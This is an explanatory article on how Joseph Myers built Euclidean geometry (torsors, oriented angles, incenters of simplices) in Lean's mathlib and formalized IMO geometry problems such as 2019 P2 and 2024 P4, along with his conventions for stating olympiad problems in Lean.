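# Joseph Myers's Euclidean geometry and olympiad problems in Lean's mathlib

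## Lean, mathlib and how Myers built Euclidean geometry in it

Lean is a programming language in which people also write mathematical proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step, so a reader who trusts the kernel need not trust the author of the proof. People still have to check whether a theorem means what its author intended, because the kernel cannot.

Most Lean proofs use mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that contributors write and review. A contributor proposes a change as a pull request, reviewers comment on it, and a maintainer merges it once it meets the library's standards. Joseph Myers built much of mathlib's Euclidean geometry this way.

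The mathlib repository also has an Archive for worked examples that do not belong in the main library, including solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A solution must be more than correct to be accepted. In *IMO 1998 Q3*, Rathgeber (2025) announced a pull request that had begun as an undergraduate course project. Kim Morrison replied that Archive proofs should be "exemplary" Lean code and that any generally useful fact belongs in the main library, even one as small as the fact that a product of odd numbers is odd. This would have meant restructuring the solution, so Rathgeber took it to Compfiles, David Renshaw's separate collection of formal competition problems.

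The IMO is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems drawn from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It became a target for Lean users through the IMO Grand Challenge, which Daniel Selsam and others launched in 2019 to build an AI that could win a gold medal. In this formal-to-formal challenge, the AI receives each problem as a Lean statement with the proof left blank and must return a proof that the kernel accepts. This avoids grading proofs written in prose, but someone still has to write the Lean statements, and those for geometry problems need a library that already contains circles and angles.

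Myers has worked as an IMO coordinator, one of the officials who settle marks with the team leaders. In *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, he also mentions that he chaired the Problem Selection Committee for IMO 2024 and wrote Lean statements of all the non-geometry problems on its shortlist before the contest.

### Points, vectors and a plane without an origin

In July 2024 a newcomer to the Lean community's chat forum, posting as Something Something (2024), asked in *Euclidean Geometry seems like missing a lot of stuff?* why mathlib had no incircles or excircles and so little about cyclic quadrilaterals. Myers answered that mathlib is a single integrated library of mathematics as a whole, and that this shapes its geometry like everything else in it. By his account, he defined two abstract structures, torsors in his fifth commit (an accepted change) and Euclidean spaces in his eighth,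 before defining angles in his tenth.

In school coordinates, (3, 4) can mean either a point or the arrow from the origin to that point. Mathlib distinguishes the two. Vectors belong to a type V, where one can add them, scale them and take inner products. Points belong to a type P, which has none of these operations. Subtracting the point B from the point A gives the vector from B to A, and adding a vector to a point gives another point. With B = (3, 0) and A = (0, 4), the difference A − B is the vector (−3, 4), and B + (−3, 4) is A again. If P and V are separate types, Lean rejects the expression A + B. The structure that joins the two types is called a torsor, and is in effect a vector space without a chosen origin. For any two points, exactly one vector leads from the first to the second.

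The early mathlib file *Euclidean spaces* already set the pattern. V is a real inner product space, P is a space with distances, and a "normed" torsor connects them by requiring the distance between two points to equal the length of the vector between them, which is 5 for A and B above. Mathlib has no special type for the Euclidean plane, so a theorem about the plane adds the hypothesis that V has dimension 2 (`finrank ℝ V = 2` in Lean). Myers recommends the same set-up for olympiad geometry. A lemma in this form applies both to ℝ² and to a tilted plane inside a larger space.

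An affine space has no origin, so the mathlib file *Affine combinations of points* defines a weighted average of points by picking a base point b and forming b + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − b). If the weights wᵢ sum to 1, the choice of b makes no difference, because its total coefficient is 1 − Σ wᵢ = 0. The incenter formula below depends on this construction.

In *Geometry* (2020), a thread that Selsam opened, Myers asked whether a line should have its own type or just be an affine subspace (the general notion that covers points, lines and planes) of dimension 1. He had found that work with lines mostly uses lemmas about affine subspaces in general, and duplicating them all for lines would be awkward. A dedicated type would also require a proof that A ≠ B before anyone could write "the line AB". Mathlib's geometry files write the line as the span of the two points. When A = B, this span is a single point,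 so a proof that needs a true line must establish A ≠ B somewhere, even though any diagram makes this nondegeneracy condition obvious.

### Angles with and without a direction

Mathlib's first angles had no direction. The message of the change that introduced them, *feat(geometry/euclidean): angles and some basic lemmas*, describes angles between 0 and π, defined through the inner product, together with versions of Pythagoras's theorem, the isosceles triangle theorem and the law of cosines. For vectors x and y the definition is

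∠(x, y) = arccos( ⟨x, y⟩ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) ).

For x = (2, 0) and y = (1, 1), the inner product is 2 and the lengths are 2 and √2, so the angle is arccos(1/√2) = π/4. *Angles between points* in mathlib defines ∠ABC as the angle between the vectors A − B and C − B. Neither definition assumes anything about the dimension of the space.

A function in Lean must return a value for every input, even where the function is undefined in ordinary mathematics. Division by zero returns 0. If y is the zero vector, the formula becomes arccos(0/0) = arccos(0) = π/2, and *Angles between vectors* in mathlib records that value. Lean users call such an arbitrary result a junk value. This one is useful because the angle between two vectors is π/2 exactly when their inner product is 0, with no exception for zero vectors. But it also makes "the angle AAB is a right angle" true, so anyone who states a problem has to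 rule out coinciding points.

Unoriented angles have a larger drawback, which is that they do not reliably add. Three rays at 0°, 120° and 240° make two successive angles of 120°, yet the angle between the first ray and the third is 120° and not 240°. Olympiad solvers get round this with directed angles, and mathlib has these too, under the name of oriented angles. They require dimension 2 and an orientation, meaning a choice of which way of turning counts as positive. The definition in mathlib's *Oriented angles* for vectors comes down to this: form the complex number

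⟨x, y⟩ + i·ω(x, y), where ω(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ in standard coordinates,

and take its argument. Here ω is the signed area of the parallelogram on x and y. For x = (2, 0) and y = (1, 1) the complex number is 2 + 2i, with argument π/4. Swapping the vectors gives 2 − 2i and −π/4. The result lives in mathlib's *The type of angles*, the real numbers modulo 2π, where −π/4 and 7π/4 are the same element. Angles now add for any three nonzero vectors. In the example of the rays, 120° + 120° = 240°, which equals −120°, the oriented angle from the first ray to the third.

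The junk value is also different: when a vector is zero, the unoriented angle is π/2, but the oriented angle is 0, because the complex number is 0 and mathlib sets the argument of 0 to 0. So the lemma in mathlib's *Oriented angles* for points that the oriented angle is plus or minus the unoriented one includes the assumption that both outer points differ from the vertex.

The generality makes simple calculations laborious. Kjos-Hanssen (2025) proved in Lean that the oriented angle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is π/2 by unfolding the definition and rewriting the area form as a volume form, but added that this was probably not the simplest solution.

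Many theorems about circles are most naturally stated using angles modulo π. The points A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), P = (−1, 0) and Q = (3/5, 4/5) lie on the unit circle, with P on the long arc between A and B and Q on the short one.

- From P, the vectors to A and B are (2, 0) and (1, 1), the pair used above. The oriented angle APB is π/4.
- From Q, the vectors are (2/5, −4/5) and (−3/5, 1/5). The complex number is −2/5 − (2/5)i, and the oriented angle AQB is −3π/4.

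The unoriented angles, π/4 and 3π/4, add up to π, by the school theorem about opposite angles of a cyclic quadrilateral. If Q were on the same arc as P, the two angles would be equal by a different school theorem. The oriented angles differ by π here and by 0 in the other case, so they are equal modulo π in both cases. The two school theorems therefore become one result, as noted in the message of the 2022 change *feat(geometry/euclidean/oriented_angle): oriented angles and rotations*.

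Mathlib expresses equality modulo π by doubling the angles, which avoids introducing a new type. Two angles agree modulo π exactly when their doubles agree modulo 2π, so the theorem takes the form 2·∡APB = 2·∡AQB. In the example the doubles are π/2 and −3π/2, which differ by a full turn. The notes in mathlib's file on vectors give this as the intended convention, and the circle theorems in mathlib's *Angles in circles and sphere* also use doubled angles.

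In 2020, before mathlib had a notion of orientation, Myers described three possible representations of angles in the thread that Selsam opened: a quotient of the real numbers in a plane with a given orientation, a real number in a fixed interval, or an abstract group that can be converted to numbers only once an orientation is given. Mathlib adopted the first, modulo 2π. Four years later, answering Something Something, Myers explained why there was no separate type for angles modulo π. Many results hold modulo 2π, and the stronger form matters when proving where points lie relative to each other. A second type would also mean duplicating many of the basic lemmas (the API) that make a definition usable.

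The circle example supports his point. The oriented angle is positive at P and negative at Q because the two points lie on opposite sides of the line AB, and reducing the angles modulo π removes this distinction. Another example is a pair of angles whose corresponding arms are parallel. Mathlib proves that their doubles are equal, and that the angles themselves are equal if the third sides of the two triangles also lie on one line.

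Unoriented angles are still needed alongside oriented ones. Myers observed in 2020 that the equal angles in an IMO problem such as IMO 2019 P2 are undirected, and that the formal version should include the problem's conditions about one point lying between two others. A proof that uses directed angles must therefore also show that the directed result implies the original one. Selsam agreed, and added that directed angles can help even in problems that mention no angles, since they give simple expressions for parallel lines, perpendicular lines, collinear points and points on a common circle.

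### From triangles to simplexes

Mathlib's *Simplex in affine space* defines a simplex of dimension n as a collection of n + 1 affinely independent points, meaning that none of them lies in the flat space, such as a line or plane, that the others span. A simplex is a segment for n = 1, a triangle for n = 2 and a tetrahedron for n = 3. A triangle defined this way is always nondegenerate.

Myers described mathlib's policy for geometry results in *IMO Grand Challenge* (2020), a thread that Han opened. Results that hold for simplexes in general dimension are stated that way, and anything that does not depend on distances or angles goes in the files on affine spaces. So *Circumcenter and circumradius* covers the circumcenter of any simplex. Results specific to triangles go in *Triangles*. Each theorem there assumes only the nondegeneracy conditions it needs, so many also hold for three points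 on a line. Myers wrote these files and the main ones on torsors, affine combinations, simplexes, both kinds of angle and the incenter, alone or with co-authors.

The policy puts some people off. Something Something gave up on contributing, partly from a lack of interest in generalizing to higher dimensions. Myers rejected the idea that Euclidean geometry is harder to formalize than other mathematics. He attributed the gaps to the small number of people who have both an interest in formal geometry and the time, skill and inclination to build general infrastructure. He suggested that those who do work on geometry in Lean often treat it as an axiomatic game of its own and keep the result in separate repositories. Both explanations can be true, since mathlib's policy of generality is what makes the infrastructure abstract.

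The incenter, which was missing when that exchange took place, shows what the generality buys. Number the vertices of a simplex, let hᵢ be the height of vertex i above the opposite face, and choose a sign sᵢ = +1 or −1 for each vertex. The file *Incenters and excenters of simplices* in mathlib builds the centre as an affine combination of the vertices with weights

wᵢ = (sᵢ/hᵢ) / S, where S = Σ sⱼ/hⱼ.

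This works because a point with weights wᵢ lies at signed distance wᵢhᵢ from face i. The distance is positive on the side where vertex i lies, and it varies linearly from 0 on the face to hᵢ at the vertex. Substituting the weights gives sᵢ/S, so the point is at the same distance 1/|S| from every face. This distance is the radius, and the signs determine which side of each face the centre lies on. All plus signs give the incenter. A single minus sign gives the excenter opposite that vertex, which is the centre of a circle or sphere that touches one face from outside and the extensions of the others.

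This can be checked by hand on the right triangle with C = (0, 0), B = (3, 0) and A = (0, 4). The heights from A, B and C are 4, 3 and 12/5, with reciprocals 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12. Reversing all the signs at once changes nothing, so there are four choices of signs.

| Signs at A, B, C | S | Weights at A, B, C | Centre | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | 1 | 1/4, 1/3, 5/12 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| +, +, − | 1/6 | 3/2, 2, −5/2 | (6, 6) | 6 |
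| −, +, + | 1/2 | −1/2, 2/3, 5/6 | (2, −2) | 2 |
| +, −, + | 1/3 | 3/4, −1, 5/4 | (−3, 3) | 3 |

The first row agrees with the classical formula in *A triangle's incenter via algebra*, which weights each vertex by the length of the opposite side divided by the perimeter, giving weights of 3/12, 4/12 and 5/12. The two methods match because the reciprocal of a height is proportional to the length of the opposite side or, in higher dimensions, to the volume of the opposite face. Eric Wieser, who had a partial development of the insphere, thought it would need facts about the measure of a triangle to be useful. Myers replied that reciprocals of heights could be used instead, without any measure theory.

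In three dimensions something happens that no triangle can show. A tetrahedron has eight choices of sign up to reversal: one insphere, four exspheres opposite a vertex, and three choices with two plus signs and two minus signs. In a regular tetrahedron all four heights equal the same h, so a two-and-two choice gives

S = (1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/h = 0.

Computing the weights then requires dividing by zero, and no such sphere exists. If a point had signed distances sᵢr to the four faces, its weights would be sᵢr/h and would sum to r·S = 0, but a point's weights must sum to 1. An irregular tetrahedron may well have such a sphere.

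Mathlib therefore defines a separate condition, `ExcenterExists`, which holds exactly when S is not zero. When S is zero, Lean still returns a sphere, with radius 0 and an arbitrary center. The radius theorem needs no exception for this case, because Lean defines 1/0 as 0, which makes |1/S| equal to 0 as well.

The insphere and the exsphere opposite each vertex must always exist, since people use them without checking that they do. For the insphere, S is a sum of positive numbers. For the exsphere opposite a vertex, the proof must show that the reciprocal of that vertex's height is smaller than the sum of the other reciprocals. In a triangle this is the triangle inequality, and in the example above it says 5/12 < 1/4 + 1/3. In 2024 Myers had a geometric argument in mind for general dimension. The projections of the other faces onto the plane of one face cover that face, so the other faces'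 total volume exceeds its volume. He expected this to be painful to formalize as stated and much easier in terms of heights. The finished file uses heights. It writes 1/hᵢ as the sum of the other reciprocals, each multiplied by the cosine of the angle between two faces, and the inequality follows because each cosine is less than 1. In a regular tetrahedron, for example, each cosine is 1/3, and the three terms of (1/3)(1/h) add up to 1/h.

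The file contains 11 definitions and 160 theorems, according to a machine-made listing, the *Documentation Verification Report*. Some theorems identify the touchpoints, where a sphere meets the faces. Others show that a triangle's touchpoints lie strictly between the right vertices, or that any point in the span of the simplex at equal distance from all the faces is the incenter or an excenter. Another copy of *Incenters and excenters of simplices* in mathlib has the same definitions and includes a lemma that a simplex has the same excenter whether one works in the whole space or in a subspace that contains it. A formal proof about a triangle inside a larger space may need this lemma, though a person working from a diagram wouldn't think to state it.

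A separate mathlib file, *Angles and incenters and excenters*, covers the incenter as the point where the angle bisectors meet. Myers had warned in 2024 that distinguishing internal from external bisectors would lead to orienting all the faces of a simplex consistently, and so to more abstract groundwork. The file's basic bisection theorem avoids this by using touchpoints. It says that if a point p lies on two faces, the unoriented angle at p between the excenter and a face's touchpoint is the same for both faces.

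## Two geometry solutions and what they cost

Myers used olympiad problems early on to find out what mathlib lacked. In *One olympiad geometry problem formalised* (2020), he announced a formal solution to a geometry problem easier than those at the IMO. He had already formalized the other three problems on the same olympiad paper, so he now had a solution in each olympiad subject. The geometry solution came with about 1,000 lines of Lean that seemed generally useful for mathlib, and he had started moving them there in four pull requests.

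Mathlib still lacked the definitions to state many olympiad geometry problems cleanly. Myers wrote that reaching all 362 past IMO problems was "just" (his quotation marks) a matter of adding many more definitions and lemmas. He considered this work as much a part of the IMO Grand Challenge as getting AIs to prove things. Selsam agreed. He expected machine learning to speed up the search for proofs, but thought people would first have to build the definitions, lemmas and tactics that made the search merely intractable rather than hopeless.

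### IMO 2019 P2

The first IMO geometry problem that Myers solved in Lean was IMO 2019 P2. In triangle ABC, point A₁ lies on side BC and point B₁ on side AC. P lies on segment AA₁ and Q on segment BB₁, with PQ parallel to AB. P₁ lies on the extension of PB₁ beyond B₁, with angle PP₁C equal to angle BAC, and Q₁ lies on the extension of QA₁ beyond A₁, with angle CQ₁Q equal to angle CBA. The task is to prove that P, Q, P₁ and Q₁ lie on one circle.

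In one numerical case, A = (−1, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1), and A₁ and B₁ are the midpoints of BC and AC. If P = (−1/4, 1/4) and Q = (1/4, 1/4), the angle conditions give P₁ = (−1, 1) and Q₁ = (1, 1). The points P, Q, P₁ and Q₁ are all at distance √17/4 from (0, 5/4).

The formal statement, which Myers's *Imo2019P2* gives in full, has these hypotheses about the nine points:

| In Lean | Meaning |
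|---|---|
| `AffineIndependent ℝ ![A, B, C]` | A, B and C form a true triangle |
| `Wbtw ℝ B A₁ C` and `Wbtw ℝ A B₁ C` | A₁ is on side BC and B₁ on side AC |
| `Wbtw ℝ A P A₁` and `Wbtw ℝ B Q B₁` | P is on segment AA₁ and Q on segment BB₁ |
| `line[ℝ, P, Q] ∥ line[ℝ, A, B]` | PQ is parallel to AB |
| `P ≠ Q` | PQ is a true line |
| `Sbtw ℝ P B₁ P₁` and `Sbtw ℝ Q A₁ Q₁` | B₁ is strictly between P and P₁, and A₁ between Q and Q₁ |
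| `∠ P P₁ C = ∠ B A C` and `∠ C Q₁ Q = ∠ C B A` | the two pairs of unoriented angles are equal |
| `C ≠ P₁` and `C ≠ Q₁` | the angles at P₁ and Q₁ have two proper arms |

The conclusion is `Concyclic` applied to the set of P, Q, P₁ and Q₁. `Wbtw` means weakly between, so the middle point may coincide with an endpoint, and `Sbtw` means strictly between. The hypothesis P ≠ Q is redundant because mathlib calls two subspaces parallel when one is a translate of the other. If P and Q were equal, the line through them would reduce to a single point, which is not a translate of a line. Myers includes the hypothesis because his convention is to state the inequality that a reference to a line implies, even if it follows from something else. He omits P ≠ P₁ because strict betweenness already implies it.

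Weak betweenness allows A₁ = C, a case no contestant would draw, so the formal proof has to exclude it. If A₁ were C, then C would lie strictly between Q and Q₁. C and Q would then be in the same direction from Q₁, so angle CQ₁Q would be zero. But this angle equals angle CBA, which can't be zero in a triangle. The formal proof needs many facts like this.

The solution itself is short on paper. Let the rays AA₁ and BB₁ meet the circumcircle of ABC again at A₂ and B₂. With directed angles modulo π, three angle chases finish the problem:

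1. ∡QPA₂ = ∡BAA₂ because PQ is parallel to AB, ∡BAA₂ = ∡BB₂A₂ because all four points are on the circumcircle, and ∡BB₂A₂ = ∡QB₂A₂ because Q is on BB₂. So P, Q, A₂ and B₂ lie on a circle ω.
2. ∡CA₂A₁ = ∡CA₂A = ∡CBA, again by the circumcircle, and ∡CBA = ∡CQ₁Q = ∡CQ₁A₁ by hypothesis. So C, Q₁, A₂ and A₁ lie on another circle.
3. ∡QQ₁A₂ = ∡A₁Q₁A₂ = ∡A₁CA₂ by that second circle. This equals ∡BCA₂ = ∡BAA₂ by the circumcircle, which equals ∡QPA₂ by the first chase. So Q₁ lies on ω, and "similarly" P₁ does too.

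In the numerical case, A₂ = (4/5, 3/5) and B₂ = (−4/5, 3/5), and both are also at distance √17/4 from (0, 5/4).

The first equality, ∡QPA₂ = ∡BAA₂, depends on where P and Q lie. The segments AA₁ and BB₁ cross at (0, 1/3). If P and Q move above the crossing, to P = (1/5, 2/5) and Q = (−1/5, 2/5), suitable points P₁ and Q₁ still exist. But the vector from P to Q then points opposite to the vector from A to B, so the two angles differ by π. Myers therefore writes this step as an equality of doubled angles, which is true in both arrangements.

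The second angle chase requires oriented angles, but the problem gives only equal *unoriented* angles at Q₁ and B, so the proof must show that the two angles turn the same way. Part of the file relates the orientations of different angles for this purpose. The proof also has to choose an orientation of the plane, since the problem doesn't supply one.

Myers bundles the points and their conditions into one Lean structure, `Imo2019q2Cfg`, to avoid passing a long list of hypotheses to every lemma. The function `symm` swaps A with B, A₁ with B₁, P with Q, and P₁ with Q₁ in a configuration. Defining it requires a proof that the swapped points also satisfy the conditions. Applying any lemma about Q₁ to the swapped configuration then gives the matching lemma about P₁.

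Even so, the word "similarly" skips a step. The file defines ω as the circle through Q, P and A₂, which becomes the circle through P, Q and B₂ in the swapped configuration. The theorem `symm_ω` proves that the two circles are equal, using the first angle chase. Without it, P₁ would be on one circle and Q₁ on another, with no proof that the circles are the same. Defining ω as a triangle's circumcircle also requires a proof that Q, P and A₂ are not collinear.

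According to the introduction to Mathlib's *IMO 2019 Q2*, most of the formal proof establishes nondegeneracy conditions that an informal solution omits. One section heading mentions properties "obvious from the diagram", and two later headings mention further obvious properties. Myers made the same point in *triangle* (2025), a thread that vxctyxeha opened after trying to prove some IMO geometry problems. He wrote that most of the length would go on nondegeneracy and on facts such as the order of points on a line or which side of a line they are on.

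### IMO 2024 P4

A geometry problem from IMO 2024 required a different part of mathlib than IMO 2019 P2 did. Let ABC be a triangle with AB < AC < BC, and let I be its incenter. X is the point on line BC, other than C, for which the line through X parallel to AC is tangent to the incircle. C is excluded because AC itself is tangent to the incircle. Y is the corresponding point for AB, with Y ≠ B. The line AI meets the circumcircle again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The problem, as stated on Skoljka, an online collection of problems, is to prove that ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

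With A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (0, 4), the incenter is (1, 1) and the incircle has radius 1. The lines x = 2 and y = 2 are tangent to the incircle and meet BC at X = (2, 4/3) and Y = (3/2, 2). P is (7/2, 7/2), K is (0, 2) and L is (3/2, 0). The cosine of angle KIL is −3/√10 and that of angle YPX is 3/√10, so the angles add up to 180°.

Myers explained in *IMO 2024 shortlist statments* (2025) that before the 2024 contest, too many definitions were missing for him to write geometry statements for the shortlist. Pull requests defining tangency and the incenter followed in spring 2025. In *Suggested formalization conventions* (2025), Myers said the incenter pull request was already 600 lines long, with significant pieces left for later. He had also written there that he might formalize a solution to IMO 2024 P4 "at some point", to complete the set for that year.

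The problem can be stated using only definitions, but the proof also needs theorems that connect them. Mathlib defines the incenter using heights, not angles, so the fact that AI bisects the angle at A, which a contestant would use first, needs a separate theorem. In the example, bisection makes angles BAP and PAC both 45°. The law of sines in the form "chord = twice the circumradius times the sine of the angle" then gives PB = PC = 5/√2. Myers had to add the bisection results and this form of the law to mathlib.

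He also added lemmas about tangents and about the second point where a line meets a circle, such as P. Other lemmas dealt with relabelling a triangle's vertices. Mathlib represents a triangle as a numbered list of vertices, so ABC and ACB are different objects, and the fact that they have the same incenter needs a proof.

Myers tracked the work in *PRs towards IMO geometry 2024 P4* (2025). He had 14 pull requests open on 4 November 2025 and 17 a week later, as reviewers merged some and he opened others. On 1 December he announced that he had completed the series, and that all six IMO 2024 problems now had formal solutions. The pull request containing the solution depended on 25 others that were still open.

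Only 12 of those 25 were ready for review, because the rest built on changes not yet merged. The number still open fell to 18 on 9 December and 13 on 26 December. Progress then slowed. On 4 January 2026 Myers asked again for reviews of the five that were ready, only one of which had any comments. On 21 February he asked again about three, including the one on angle bisection and the incenter, open since October. The final proof had still not been merged, nearly twelve weeks after he finished it. The angle bisection pull request has probably been merged since, because mathlib has a file on the same subject. An undated problem list from Compfiles shows the other five IMO 2024 problems as solved and has no entry for P4.

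Two of those five are also long solutions by Myers. IMO 2024 P3 concerns sequences in which, from some point on, each term counts how often the previous term has appeared so far. Starting from 1, this gives 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, ... The problem is to prove that the terms in odd positions or those in even positions eventually repeat in a cycle. The solution in Mathlib's *IMO 2024 Q3* first shows that the sequence eventually alternates between small numbers, which recur forever, and big ones. It then shows that the small numbers become periodic. The proof uses dozens of lemmas, only two of which are labelled with the numbers of lemmas in the informal solution.

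IMO 2024 P5 asks how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a board of 2024 rows and 2023 columns with hidden monsters. The answer is 3. In Mathlib's *IMO 2024 Q5*, Myers first defines a strategy as a function that takes the results of earlier attempts and returns the next path. Two attempts can't guarantee a crossing, because there may be a monster in the first cell the snail reaches in the second row, and another in the first cell it reaches in the third row on the next attempt. In the winning strategy, the snail first sweeps the second row to find its monster. If the monster is not at an edge, the snail tries to pass it on one side and, if that fails, on the other. If it is at an edge, a zigzag path either succeeds or reveals a safe route for the third attempt. Myers defines reflections of the board so that the proof for the left edge also covers the right, much as `symm` handles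 "similarly" in IMO 2019 P2.

### Is geometry hard to formalize?

When Something Something asked why so much geometry was missing, Ruben Van de Velde suggested limited interest and geometry "not being particularly easy to formalize". Myers accepted only the first sort of reason, and blamed a shortage of people to build general infrastructure. He added that he had needed 200 pull requests to reach one IMO geometry solution, and that someone prepared to make only 10 would probably not get far in filling the gaps.

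The second solution, to IMO 2024 P4, took about 100 pull requests. In January 2026, Kevin Buzzard asked Myers how many had gone into just stating the problem, and Myers replied that most were for proving it. Counting the definitions of inspheres and tangency would bring the total to a little over 100.

One would expect a fall from 200 to 100 if the main work was building infrastructure, since the first 200 included foundations such as torsors and angles that the second solution could reuse. But these are only two problems, and a third could still take a lot of work. In November 2025 Myers told vxctyxeha to expect at least tens of pull requests for an IMO geometry solution, unless it needed almost exactly what earlier ones had needed.

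The counts are a poor measure of how hard each step was, because Myers splits his work into small pieces and proves results in more generality than one problem requires, which raises the counts. In April 2025, before the main series began, Myers wrote that missing supporting lemmas are not generally hard to prove or work around. Something Something thought that almost any IMO problem could be formalized with coordinates, but doubted that this was a good approach. Using coordinates would avoid much of the infrastructure but leave little that the next problem could reuse.

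Van de Velde still has a point, because IMO 2019 P2 came after those 200 pull requests and most of its proof was still about facts that a diagram makes obvious. More lemmas can shorten such arguments, but someone has to apply them in every new configuration. Problems outside geometry can also need a lot of preparation, as the snail problem shows. However, the definitions for the snail stay in its own file, while those for an incenter belong in the library and must satisfy its reviewers.

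The dates of the P4 series support Myers's explanation. He finished the remaining work less than four weeks after opening the thread, but review then took three times as long and was still incomplete. Mathlib is evidently short of people to review geometry as well as people to write it.

### Mathlib or Compfiles

Myers argues for putting general lemmas in mathlib because they can be reused, and he calls reuse one of the main benefits of formalizing competition solutions. His own work provides direct evidence of it. His solution to IMO 2019 P2 imports mathlib's files on angles in circles and on second intersections. The work for IMO 2024 P4 extended both files, adding the law of sines to the one on angles in circles.

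He also argued in 2024 that contributing in small pieces is much easier than finishing a project elsewhere and then facing a large backlog, which reviewers may want reworked. He acknowledged that academics who contribute this way would have no single repository to present in a paper as their project. By contrast, in *Fall 23 project* (2023), Sedláček proposed that a Rutgers seminar formalize IMO geometry problems using a separate library of synthetic geometry.

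Finished solutions can be added to Compfiles more quickly than to mathlib's Archive. In *IMO 1996 P3 video* (2025), Renshaw said that he liked working in Compfiles because progress there doesn't have to wait for mathlib review. He said the Archive's advantages were stricter review and probably a better assurance that someone will keep a solution working as mathlib changes. In the same thread, Jovan Gerbscheid mentioned a mathlib pull request with a solution to IMO 2020 P6 that had sat untouched because the supporting lemmas he wanted to develop for it "never went through".

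An undated count of Compfiles gives 318 problems and 285 solutions. Only 17 of the problems are in geometry, with 12 solved, compared with 149 in algebra, with 140 solved. Compfiles skips review but still has a shortage of geometry because it depends on mathlib for its definitions.

In *IMO problems*, a 2024 thread that Hernández opened, Myers proposed that the Archive should hold solutions to all past IMO problems and to problems from one or two other competitions of a different kind, leaving the wider range to Compfiles. He added that an Archive solution isn't meant to establish that a result is true, so a newcomer could learn from contributing a second solution to a problem that already had one.

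A solution to an algebra problem that needs no new lemmas loses little by going straight to Compfiles. Geometry gains more from mathlib, but delays there also affect other people. When vxctyxeha asked about the incenter, the definition was already available, but Myers warned that it wouldn't be much use for many problems until the pull request on angle bisection was merged. Solutions published in the Archive can also appear in Compfiles, which imported both IMO 2019 P2 and Myers's *Imo2024P5* from there.

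## How to state an olympiad problem in Lean, and which geometry problems still lack definitions

The statement in an Archive or Compfiles file is often written to suit the solution below it. Myers's Archive file for IMO 2024 P5 describes a board with N + 2 rows, N + 1 columns and N monsters, because the solution works for general N, and the actual numbers appear only at the end. In January 2025 he published IMOLean, a repository of standalone problem statements and the conventions they follow. Its version of the problem has 2024 rows, 2023 columns and 2022 monsters, as in the contest. In Myers's thread announcing the repository, Marcelo Fornet worried that a generalized statement could be a big hint. Kim Morrison and Myers replied that the advice to generalize was only for files that contain a solution.

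Under Myers's conventions, a statement has to cover everything the contestants had to find or prove. It should also stay close to the wording they received and be idiomatic Lean, and these two aims can conflict. IMO 2022 P1 has 2n coins, n of each of two types. The Lean version states only that n of the 2n coins are of one type, since the other n must then be of the other type. IMO 2024 P1 includes a definition of the floor function for contestants who may not know it, but the Lean version uses mathlib's floor function, which comes with lemmas.

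### The answer and the proof

Myers illustrates the layout with a toy file, `IMO1637P6`, in which the problem is Fermat's Last Theorem. The line `def answer : Set ℕ := sorry` declares that the answer is a set of natural numbers and leaves its value blank for the solver to fill in. The theorem `result`, whose proof is also left blank, states that `answer` equals the set of all n for which some positive a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The right answer is {1, 2}, because n = 0 would require 1 + 1 = 1 and Fermat's Last Theorem rules out every n ≥ 3.

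This is standard mode, in which the solver has to find the answer as a contestant would. In easy mode, the file would already contain the answer, {1, 2}, and the solver would only have to prove it. The choice of mode affects most problems on a modern olympiad paper. Myers (2025) pointed out in *IMO 2025 problem statements* that all five non-geometry problems at IMO 2025 were "determine" problems.

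In standard mode, a solver can cheat by copying the set from the theorem into `answer`, so that the theorem equates a set with itself. The proof is then `rfl`, Lean's term for "both sides are the same", and the kernel accepts it. Myers therefore wants a human to judge whether the answer actually answers the question. A program could require a list of numbers for this problem, but other answers are formulas or families of functions, and it is hard to give a general rule for when one of those merely restates the question. The solution checker in Compfiles also prints the answer for a person to judge. For IMO 2022 P2, it prints the set whose only member is the function 1/x.

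Eric Wieser suggested a different layout. He would define a proposition `Question answer`, meaning that the given answer is correct, and ask for a proof of `Question sorry`. The file could then leave out the theorem and contain no `sorry`. One could also prove that two formal versions of a problem are equivalent without first choosing an answer. Myers replied that this layout is less idiomatic when a problem has hypotheses, because they would no longer come before the colon in the theorem, where Lean users expect them. He added that the equivalence is simple to state only if both versions use the same type for the answer. He kept his layout but accepted Wieser's advice to import all of mathlib instead of a minimal list of files, because such a list would break whenever someone split a file.

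### Subtraction that stops at zero

Junk values can change what a problem means. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers truncates, so 3 − 5 is 0. Myers recalls that an AI attempt at IMO 2001 P6 ran into a faulty statement from miniF2F, a benchmark of formal competition problems. The statement was faulty because it used this subtraction.

The problem gives integers a > b > c > d > 0 with

ac + bd = (b + d + a − c)(b + d − a + c)

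and asks for a proof that ab + cd is not prime. One example is a = 21, b = 18, c = 14, d = 1, where the left side is 312 and the right side is 26 × 12 = 312. Suppose someone types the equation into Lean as it stands, using natural numbers. Lean computes the last factor from left to right: 18 + 1 − 21 gives 0, and adding 14 gives 14. The right side becomes 26 × 14 = 364, so the example no longer satisfies the hypothesis.

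No other example satisfies it either. If a > b + d, the last factor becomes c, and the equation reduces to (b − c)(c − d) = 0, which is impossible when b > c > d. If a ≤ b + d, nothing is truncated, but the true equation has no solutions in that range, because it rearranges to a² − ac + c² = b² + bd + d² and the left side is too small. A prover could therefore "solve" this version by deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses, without any argument about primes. Writing the factor as b + d + c − a would fix the statement.

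Myers's general rule is that nobody should have to prove anything about junk values. If a hypothesis contains a division, the formal statement also assumes that the divisor isn't zero. If the division is in the conclusion, the solver has to prove that the divisor isn't zero. A function defined on the positive reals has the positive reals as its domain in Lean, since a function on all reals would also have values that aren't part of the problem. Myers allows exceptions where the result is plainly right anyway, such as n(n − 1)/2, which contains a junk value when n = 0 but still equals 0.

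### Definitions inside a problem

Myers writes separate Lean definitions for terms that a problem introduces and for any condition he would otherwise have to write twice. IMO 2024 P5 needs definitions of the board, the placing of the monsters, a path and a strategy. The definition of a strategy needs care because a strategy may use only what earlier attempts have revealed. With 2022 monsters and 2023 columns, one column is always free. If a strategy could depend on where the monsters are, the snail could go straight down that column, and the answer would be 1 instead of 3.

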